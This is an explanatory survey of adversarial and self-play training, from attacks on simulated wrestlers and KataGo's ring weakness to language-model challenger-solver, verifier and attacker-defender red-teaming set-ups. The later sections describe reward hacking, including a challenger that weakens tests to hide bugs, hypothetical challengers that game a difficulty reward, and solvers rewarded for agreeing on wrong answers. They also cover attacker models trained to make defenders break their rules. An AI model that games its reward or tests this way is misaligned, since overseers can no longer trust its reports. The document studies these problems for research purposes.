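Training against only the latest opponent produced the fewest wins for both bodies, although the humanoid lost just as often when trained against the whole history. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the oldest humanoids were useless as opponents because they fell over within a few steps, whereas an ant that moves at random in a small ring is still hard to beat. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes games wasted on opponents that are too weak or too strong. The usual remedy is to favour past opponents that are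 still challenging, as OpenAI Five's training did.

These results differ from those in the card game Big 2, where agents did slightly better when they trained against the current policy than against saved ones. Patwa suggests that a variety of old opponents might still help in longer training, which would be consistent with the Sumo results, since those runs were much longer.

Training against past versions didn't prevent every kind of overfitting. After very long training, agents did well against their own training partners but poorly against opponents from runs with other random seeds. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three policies in a shared pool, where each played against the others and their past versions. The best humanoid from the pool clearly beat the best of three trained separately, but pooling made little difference for ants.

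In each group, Bansal and colleagues picked the agent with the highest recent training reward, which probably favoured the agents trained in a pool. Agents in a pool earn that reward against shared opponents, so it helps identify the strongest one. An agent trained alone earns it against its own past versions, so a high reward may only mean that those versions were weak.

The wrestlers also passed a test without an opponent. In a simulated wind, a Sumo humanoid stayed up for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force, compared with 179 for a humanoid that had only learned to walk. This was good evidence of balance, but it turned out to be a poor predictor of how the agents would cope with an unusual opponent.

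### Winning while lying on the ground

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, froze the agents that Bansal and colleagues had published and trained attackers against these victims with PPO, rewarding only the final result. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against random old versions of their opponents, so each attacker had less than 3% of a victim's experience.

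In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker from the original training stopped the runner in 47% of games. The new blocker stopped the runner in 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Attackers in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground.

In Sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One humanoid victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

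The change of rules may have helped the fallen blocker. When Bansal and colleagues trained the runner, a blocker that stopped it earned +1,000 if the blocker was standing at the end and 0 if it wasn't, so the runner probably met few blockers that lay down on purpose. Gleave and colleagues counted every failure to cross the line as a win for the blocker.

However, unusual behavior alone wasn't enough. Opponents that moved at random or went limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, though they won 30–50% in Kick and Defend.

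To check whether the fallen blocker simply got in the way, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner. They replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The entries are the blocker's win rate:

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against an ordinary blocker but beats the attacker almost every time. The attacker must therefore have won through what the runner saw, because physically blocking the runner would have worked at least as well against a blind one. Activity recorded inside the victims' networks fits this explanation, since it was different against attackers than against normal opponents.

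The attacks worked poorly in Sumo with ants. Gleave and colleagues think the humanoids were more vulnerable because an attacker controls more of what they observe (24 numbers describing its joints, compared with 15 for an ant). But an ant may just be harder to topple, because it has four legs and a low body. Comparing the two bodies can't separate these explanations. Hiding some of a humanoid's joints from its opponent would be a better test.

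Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them.

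### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. Let $u(\mu,\pi)$ be the expected score of policy $\mu$ against a frozen policy $\pi$. The best response and the exploitability of $\pi$ are

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\arg\max_{\mu}\,u(\mu,\pi),\qquad e(\pi)=\max_{\mu}\,u(\mu,\pi)-v$$

where $v$ is the value of the game to the attacker, meaning its expected score when both sides play an equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game $v$ is 0. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0 and no policy can have less.

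Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Against a copy of itself it scores 0 on average. Three simple opponents do the following against it:

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Paper | 60% | 20% | +0.4 |
| Scissors | 20% | 60% | −0.4 |

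Mixing the three moves gives an average of these scores, so no strategy does better against this player than always choosing paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.4. Its self-play score is 0, but so is that of a player that always chooses rock, whose exploitability is 1, and that of one that chooses each move a third of the time, whose exploitability is 0.

In rock-paper-scissors there are only three opponents to check. In a large game, researchers have to train an attacker $\hat\mu$ and hope that it comes close to the best response. Whatever it learns, it can't score more than the best response does:

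$$u(\hat\mu,\pi)-v\ \le\ e(\pi)$$

A trained attacker's score therefore gives a lower bound on the player's weakness. If training stopped at an attacker that played paper half the time and rock the other half, it would score 0.2 and understate the weakness by half. An attacker stuck on rock would score 0 and make the player look safe, so a failed attack may only mean that the attacker learned badly. One successful attacker is enough to prove that a weakness exists and establish a bound, so Gleave and colleagues could fairly report the best of five attackers for each victim.

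You Shall Not Pass isn't symmetric and nobody knows its game-theoretic value, so the 86% can't be converted to an exploitability figure. But the runner and its original blocker weren't in a Nash equilibrium, since another blocker did far better against the same runner.

Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead used search and reinforcement learning to train approximate best responses. Their estimates converged to the true exploitability in small games, which gives some support for using the method in games where the true value is unknown.

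*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses such estimates to track the progress of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Attackers won about 1.0 per round against Solly after 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Unlike a self-play score, attackers' winnings should fall as an agent becomes less exploitable. However, each attacker trained for the same million steps, so some of the drop may be because weaknesses became harder to find rather than smaller.

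In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO attackers ended up winning more than half their games against policies from every training method tested. The text concludes that none of these methods produced an equilibrium or came close to one. In a symmetric game, any reliable win rate above 50% rules out an exact equilibrium, but a policy that loses 51% of its games could still be very close to one, so the second part of the conclusion depends on how far the attackers' win rates exceeded 50%.

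Another kind of attack changes the game itself. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests an adversary that removes some of the victim's legal actions. In Leduc, a small poker game, targeted removal had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a version with 50 states and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531. Victims didn't recover with further training. This is evidence that the victims are brittle, but it doesn't bound how exploitable they are in the original game, where opponents can't remove actions.

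### Attacks on KataGo

The simulated athletes were clumsy by human standards, so their weakness might have been due to a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called liberties.

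KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. It improves on the network's first guess by searching through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move. KataGo learned by self-play, and Wang and colleagues trained their attackers in a similar way with some changes:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't end up imitating KataGo.
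2. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. The attacker starts from a random network against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or to one that searches more.

The first attacker was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing when the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use, then passed too, which ended the game. Under those rules, a few hopeless stones were enough to spoil KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so this win depended on a technicality. A simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing early made the attacker lose all of its next 1,000 games.

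Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often realises its mistake only one move before the capture. The training took about 14% of KataGo's own computing budget. These are the results against KataGo without the patch:

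| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If the players play each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0, and a 97.3% win rate against KataGo means its exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1.

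The attacker is a poor Go player, and Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The project's page *Human games* notes that this match was slightly unfair, because the attacker's search expected Wang to move like KataGo. Even so, the results form a cycle that no set of Elo ratings can represent: an amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs.

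Self-play was unlikely to expose the weakness because both players had it. A copy of KataGo that misjudges rings won't try to capture one, and large rings are rare in ordinary games. The misjudgement therefore decided very few training games, and KataGo's win rate against itself would have been 50% with or without the weakness.

### Defences that stopped only known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, a new version had won all 50 games against the original attacker with only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

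Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued practice on ring positions. Another was a simulated arms race over nine rounds, in which the defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then looked for a new way to win. In the last, they replaced the type of network. The table shows some of the attacks on the defended programs:

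| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | new, without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | final attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | new ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different network | retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

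In the attack without rings, KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no good reason and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attack used 6% as much computing as the defender, and the new attack on the arms-race defender used less than 5%.

With enough search, the defenders in the arms race beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. A new attacker with no access to those rounds still found a way to win, so the defenders had made what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress, but not global progress.

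These experiments also show that a failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat all three even when they searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Similarly, the new ring attacker won only 4% of games against the last defender at 4,096 visits, but this did not mean that search had solved the problem, since the race's final attacker still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

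An attacker's 42% win rate gives no useful bound on exploitability, because an equal opponent would win 50%. It's still alarming, because these attackers follow what Tseng and colleagues call a weak, degenerate strategy, and a superhuman program shouldn't lose two games in five to it. Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge a program by whether it makes losing blunders that a human wouldn't, and all three defences failed by that standard.

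The change of network tested a possible cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring points. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such a network may judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. For example, it might count liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, which works for a branching group but can count the same liberties repeatedly when the stones form a ring.

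Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, it played at roughly the level of top humans, but it still lost to ring attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a mixture of convolutional and transformer layers against the ring attacker, and Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may make the problem worse. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that meets only opponents like itself has little reason to explore unusual positions.

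Finding attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. If it took less, defenders could practise against many more attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that might help, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent does badly, without training an attacker. These situations are useful for practice, but an opponent can use them only if it can bring them about.

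In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the problem positions correctly because of the added examples. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because capturing races can combine in far too many ways for examples to cover them all.

### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, whose pool of frozen opponents came up in the first section, had attackers built into its training. Its league contained three kinds of learning agent. According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), they trained as follows:

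- Main agents played against themselves and all the frozen past players in the league.
- Main exploiters played against the main agents.
- League exploiters played against all the frozen past players.

*TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a smaller imitation of AlphaStar's league, reports that AlphaStar had twelve learning agents. There was one main agent for each of StarCraft's three races, and each main agent had one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

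A main exploiter is an approximate best response to a main agent, though that agent keeps learning while the exploiter trains. Exploiters periodically added frozen copies of themselves to the league, so the main agents had to practise against players that exploited their weaknesses. After adding a copy, an exploiter could return to its starting point, a policy trained on human games. This probably helped it find a different weakness instead of refining its attack on the last one. League exploiters also looked for weaknesses shared by all the past players, which won't show up when those players play each other.

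The exploiters' win rates are also a better measure of progress than a main agent's results against itself. If a new exploiter takes longer than earlier ones to start winning, the main agent has probably become harder to exploit. But the win rates still give only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals were far better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's undirected ones, so the original exploiters must have missed some.

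*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. That figure measures strength against people who mostly play in ordinary ways. Wang and colleagues list AlphaStar's league training among methods that may be more robust than plain self-play, but testing this directly would require freezing AlphaStar and training new attackers against it, as they did with KataGo.

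### Whether rare losing lines matter

KataGo is still an extremely strong player on average, because positions that hardly ever arise have little effect on its results. A program that wins 99% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know the attack still wins 98.9% overall if one opponent in a thousand knows it. The weakness may never matter to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games.

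The early-passing patch shows how an average can miss such a weakness. The patch cut the first attacker's win rate from 99.9% to zero. Yet without search, the patched version won only 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, which would put its Elo rating about 31 points lower. Anyone choosing by these match results would have kept the unpatched version, even though the attacker beat it almost every time.

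Learning to defend against rare lines of play can also make an agent weaker elsewhere, as it did for the runner that practised against both blockers. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go involves no fundamental conflict between average and worst-case strength, and in principle an equilibrium policy would be safe against every opponent. But real networks have limited capacity and training time, so a developer who cares only about typical games has some reason to use both on typical positions.

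The reply fails when opponents can choose what to play. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, points out that the ring positions are rare in human games but that a simple strategy produces them reliably. If half of the opponents in the example learn the attack, the program's win rate drops from 98.9% to 51%. Humans can learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

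## Language models trained or evolved against each other

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to find KataGo's weaknesses, and researchers now use the same approach to improve large language models. They also have one model set tasks for another or check its answers. The rules of Go determine who won, but in these newer set-ups the designers decide what counts as a good task, a correct judgement or a successful attack. The meaning of a rising reward curve therefore depends on the details of their reward formula.

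### A challenger that earns reward for difficult bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to play two roles. As the challenger, the model explores a real code repository, changes the code so some tests fail, and weakens the tests to hide the bug. As the solver, it receives the broken code and a record of what the weakened tests used to check, and it has to make all the tests pass.

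The solver makes eight attempts at each bug, and $s$ is the fraction that succeed. The challenger's reward is

$$r_{\text{challenger}}=\begin{cases}1-1.8\,s & \text{if some attempts succeed and others fail}\\ -0.8 & \text{if all eight succeed or all eight fail}\\ -1 & \text{if the bug fails the consistency checks}\end{cases}$$

The consistency checks run the tests to confirm that the bug exists and that every changed file contributes to it. A solver attempt earns +1 if all tests pass and −1 if they don't, so the solver's average reward is $2s-1$. For bugs that the solver sometimes fixes, the two roles' rewards nearly cancel:

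$$(1-1.8s)+(2s-1)=0.2s$$

| Successful attempts | Challenger | Solver (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 0.025 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.575 | 0.75 | 0.175 |

From the first row to the last, the solver's average reward rises by 1.5, but the total rises by only 0.15.

### Why the solve rate can stay flat

Logging the solver separately avoids the cancellation but leaves a bigger problem, which is easiest to see with the simpler reward $s(1-s)$. This reward is zero when the solver always or never succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. Over eight attempts, $s$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/8$, so

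$$\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]=p-\left(p^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{8}\right)=\frac{7}{8}\,p(1-p)$$

The expected reward peaks at $p=0.5$, where it is $7/32\approx0.22$. The factor of 7/8 reflects the noise in a small sample, since a task with even odds sometimes produces 0 or 8 successes by chance. With a single attempt, $s$ would always be 0 or 1, so the challenger's reward would always be 0.

Wei and colleagues' own reward favours harder bugs. Its expected value works out as

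$$1-1.8\left[p+(1-p)^8\right]$$

which peaks at a solve rate of about 26%. (Wei and colleagues give the optimum as around 0.2.) The second term keeps the challenger from aiming lower, because a bug that the solver rarely fixes will often survive all eight attempts and cost the challenger 0.8.

A challenger that maximises either reward pushes the solve rate back towards the level that earns it the most, by making the bugs harder when the solver improves and easier when it gets worse. The simple reward is highest at a 50% solve rate, so the rate could stay there for the whole run whether the solver got better, got worse or didn't change. To find out which happened, a developer could save early bugs and have the latest solver attempt them.

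An average solve rate of 50% doesn't show that the challenger is setting problems of intermediate difficulty. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes training in which the solver's answers lost their variety, so it solved each problem either almost always or almost never. If half the problems have a solve rate $s$ of 100% and the other half 0%, the average is still 50%, but $s(1-s)$ is zero for every problem, and the challenger has nothing to learn from. This is a form of disengagement in which neither side has become dominant.

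### Tunnel vision

A capable challenger could also earn the maximum reward while teaching the solver very little. Wei and colleagues describe a challenger whose test passes at random with the ideal probability, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to be deterministic wouldn't entirely prevent this, because a test could calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code.

Their "tunnel-vision" challenger picks one kind of task and, without cheating, controls the difficulty with a single setting, such as the length of the numbers to be multiplied. It could also chain tasks together so that the solver has to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds at each task with probability 0.9, a chain of seven has a solve rate of $0.9^7\approx48\%$. If the solver improves to 0.95, a chain of 14 brings the rate back to about 49%. The solver has improved only at this kind of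 task, and the old bugs from such a run would test nothing else.

These strategies are theoretical, but simpler versions occur in practice. When Wei and colleagues told the challenger only to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver trained on them did worst. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a challenger whose reward also peaks when the solver scores one half. Without extra checks, the challenger produced generic tasks unrelated to the documents it was supposed to use.

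Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large, varied collections of real code and stopping training well before the challenger finds its best strategy. In their experiment, the challenger may not have come close to it. Replacing the difficulty reward with +1 for a consistent bug and −1 for an inconsistent one barely changed the results. They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy for the challenger to learn what makes a bug hard. The difficulty reward may therefore have been too weak to hold the solve rate steady, which makes that rate even harder to interpret.

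### Measuring progress on other people's bugs

Because of these problems, Wei and colleagues measured progress on two outside benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) and SWE-Bench Pro (731). Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on the first and 7.8 on the second. Throughout training, the self-play model also scored higher than a model trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated.

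These gains are good evidence of progress because no challenger adjusts the benchmarks' difficulty, and the solver never saw problems described in ordinary language, as the benchmarks' are, during self-play. The larger gain is also about five times the standard error of 2 points that Wei and colleagues report as typical for SWE-bench Verified.

Outside benchmarks have also revealed cases where self-play stopped working. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), R-Zero, an earlier challenger-solver system, typically levels off or gets worse after three rounds, drifting back towards the original model's ability. *R-Diverse* promotes variety across rounds and in the skills its questions require, and its solver kept improving for five rounds. This fits the worry about tunnel vision, although the comparison comes from the paper that proposes the competing method. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that smaller models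 often stop improving within a few rounds, while larger ones improve more slowly but for longer.

### Full agreement on wrong answers

A solver's reward can also rise while its accuracy falls to almost zero. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write Python programs and predict their output. In some runs, the solver answered each question 16 times, and each attempt earned $k/16$, where $k$ was the number of attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not it was correct. If all 16 attempts gave the same wrong answer, each earned the maximum reward of 1.

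The outcome depended on a filter that admitted a program to the training data only if it ran properly and gave the same output twice. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training, compared with about 14% before:

| Solver's reward | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agreement between attempts | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, the gap between the agreement reward and actual accuracy reached nearly 1 within about 200 steps, which means the solver was earning almost full reward for answers that were almost all wrong.

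Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the filter. Their second experiment, which used a tiny artificial language where every expression has exactly one answer, qualifies this conclusion. Solvers rewarded for correct answers didn't collapse without the filter, although they stayed near their starting level.

An average over several tests also hid a collapse. Pu and colleagues weakened the filter to different degrees by letting through a fixed share of the programs it would normally reject. Accuracy at predicting outputs was 65.1% when that share was 20%, but 0.4% when it was 40%. In the 40% run, a broader average that included easier and less closely related tasks was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. The run would have looked harmless compared with its own start. Comparing it with the strict-filter run, which reached 61.9% on the same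 average, would have exposed the problem.

### A verifier rewarded for a mistake

In *MarsRL*, the models work together, so their rewards don't cancel. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MarsRL*, trained a solver, a verifier and a corrector to answer mathematics problems as a team. They point out that a shared reward for the final answer can reward a bad judgement:

1. The solver gives a correct solution.
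2. The verifier reports an error that isn't there.
3. The corrector reworks the solution and again reaches the correct answer.

The final answer is right, so a shared reward would be positive for all three agents, and training would make the verifier more likely to reject correct solutions. The same credit assignment problem produces lazy agents in hunting teams, but here the verifier does active harm.

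Liu and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own reward. The solver and corrector earn a positive reward if their own answer matches the reference answer, and the verifier earns one if it judges the solution correctly. The table compares the signs of the two kinds of reward in three cases:

| What happened | Shared reward for all three | Solver's own | Verifier's own | Corrector's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
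| Correct solution, wrongly rejected, final answer right | + | + | − | + |
| Wrong solution, rightly rejected, final answer right | + | − | + | + |
| Wrong solution, rightly rejected, final answer wrong | − | − | + | − |

Even with separate rewards, the verifier's average is still hard to interpret. The original solver got 86.5% of the problems in the AIME 2025 competition right, so a verifier that approved everything would judge 86.5% of its solutions correctly without catching any errors. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked how well the verifier detected errors. Detection improved most when they preferentially gave the verifier wrong solutions to judge.

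They then trained the whole team, only the solver, or only the other two roles, and tested each version on AIME 2025 and another set of problems, BeyondAIME. The entries are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | AIME, solver alone | AIME, team | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Solver only | 89.5 | 90.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
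| Verifier and corrector only | 90.4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| All three | 91.1 | 93.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

Before training, the verifier and corrector made the results slightly worse. After full training, they added 2.2 points on AIME and 3.6 on BeyondAIME. But Liu and colleagues report no run that used a shared reward with everything else unchanged, so their results don't show that the separate rewards caused the improvement.

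Training the verifier and corrector also improved the solver more than training the solver did. One model plays all three roles, and Liu and colleagues think the careful reasoning it learned while checking carried over to solving. If so, even separate reward curves for each role don't show which role's training caused an improvement.

A better test, similar to cross-play, is to pair the trained verifier and corrector with solvers from other developers. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the solver, they raised its AIME score from 86.2% to 91.2%, compared with 88.3% when DeepSeek checked and corrected its own work.

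### Attackers that succeed by repeating themselves

In attacker-defender training, one model writes prompts meant to make another break its rules, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the attack worked. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a typical reward. If the judge scores an attack's success as $A$, the attacker receives $A$ and the defender receives $1-A$, so the two rewards always sum to 1. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses complementary rewards, but one model plays both roles.

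The separate rewards can also mislead. A defender that refuses every request would score perfectly against attacks but be useless, so *MAGIC* (2026) trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. It also first trains the attacker on examples of attacks, because an attacker that always fails has no successes to learn from.

An attacker's success rate can rise as its range of attacks shrinks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that Tava could measure how far apart the eight attacks were. Dividing the average distance by that of the untrained attacker gives the share of diversity retained. These are the results after 24 attacker updates and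 12 defender updates:

| Run | Rise in first-attempt success against the original defender | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 points | 63% |
| 2 | 58 points | 61% |
| 3 | 77 points | 63% |

The attackers lost more than a third of their variety while their success curves looked excellent, though they still used more than one attack. A defender that trains against them meets a narrower range of attacks and may learn little about the rest.

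Tava separated the attacker's learning from the defender's by scoring success against a frozen copy of the original defender. Against the current defender, the median attack success rate rose from 4% at the start of the runs to 40% at the end, so the defender was falling behind. The defender had probably still learned something, since the attackers did even better against the original defender. But the two success rates come from different requests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the defender had learned.

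An attacker's loss of diversity is more likely to come from a reward that depends only on success than from the defender learning to refuse some attacks, which leaves fewer that work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested the defender's effect by freezing it in one run. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker retained 50% of its diversity against the frozen defender and 89% against a learning one, so a changing defender seems to delay the narrowing. Attacks that resembled earlier winners succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so the reward favored producing similar attacks.

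Each condition had only one run, and the 89% may be unusually high. In all three earlier runs, which also had a learning defender, diversity first fell below 75% between the tenth and twelfth updates. The 50% is still far lower, so narrowing doesn't seem to require a learning defender, but the size of the delay is uncertain.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. Many attacks developed for one of nine frozen defenders failed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. For the final GPT-Red attacker, the team judged diversity by reading the attacks, which is weaker evidence than a measurement like Tava's.

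A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues shows that a falling success rate does not necessarily mean an attacker is losing skill. The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly as the defender learned to resist its current attacks, while the defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily. Wallace and colleagues also let attackers from different stages of training play defenders from different stages, much like the grids from the robot experiments. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, so they had not forgotten how to beat the old ones. This grid covers only one type of task, but it rules out simple cycling on that type. Attackers trained without a learning defender improved mainly against the defender they had trained with and did worse against others.

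### Evolving programs in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a virtual computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and edits the warriors, and an algorithm keeps the better ones. This is evolution rather than reinforcement learning, because the model does not learn from the results.

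In each round, the algorithm evolves a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds, which no longer change. The title refers to the Red Queen effect, which the fitness score makes hard to see. In a battle between $N$ warriors, the survivors at each moment share the available points equally, and the points for the whole battle add up to $N$, so the average fitness is 1 however well the warriors fight. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the winner scores 1.5.

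The champion's own fitness is also hard to compare between rounds. As more old champions join the battle, the highest possible score rises with $N$, so a higher score may only mean that there were more opponents to outlive.

Kumar and colleagues therefore tested warriors against programs written by people. They first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human ones. But this figure counts a human warrior if *any* evolved warrior beat or tied with it. If every evolved warrior had matched only the opponent it evolved against, the combined figure would have been 100%, even though the average warrior would have matched only 0.3% of the human ones. The actual average was 27.9%, so most of the warriors were specialists.

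They then ran the full method 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. To measure generality, they matched each champion one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors and calculated the share it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds, and one of the better warriors beat or tied 84.5% of the human-written warriors.

Evolving warriors against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. But generality rose even when each warrior evolved only against the latest champion, so a lineage can contain many cycles and still improve against outside opponents. This is possibly because every round started with copies of all earlier champions as material for new warriors, which kept old strategies available even when the old champions were no longer opponents.

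Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. The trend was weak and appeared only across many runs. Where it holds, an opponent from another run is a less independent test than it seems, because both runs may have arrived at the same strategy and weaknesses.
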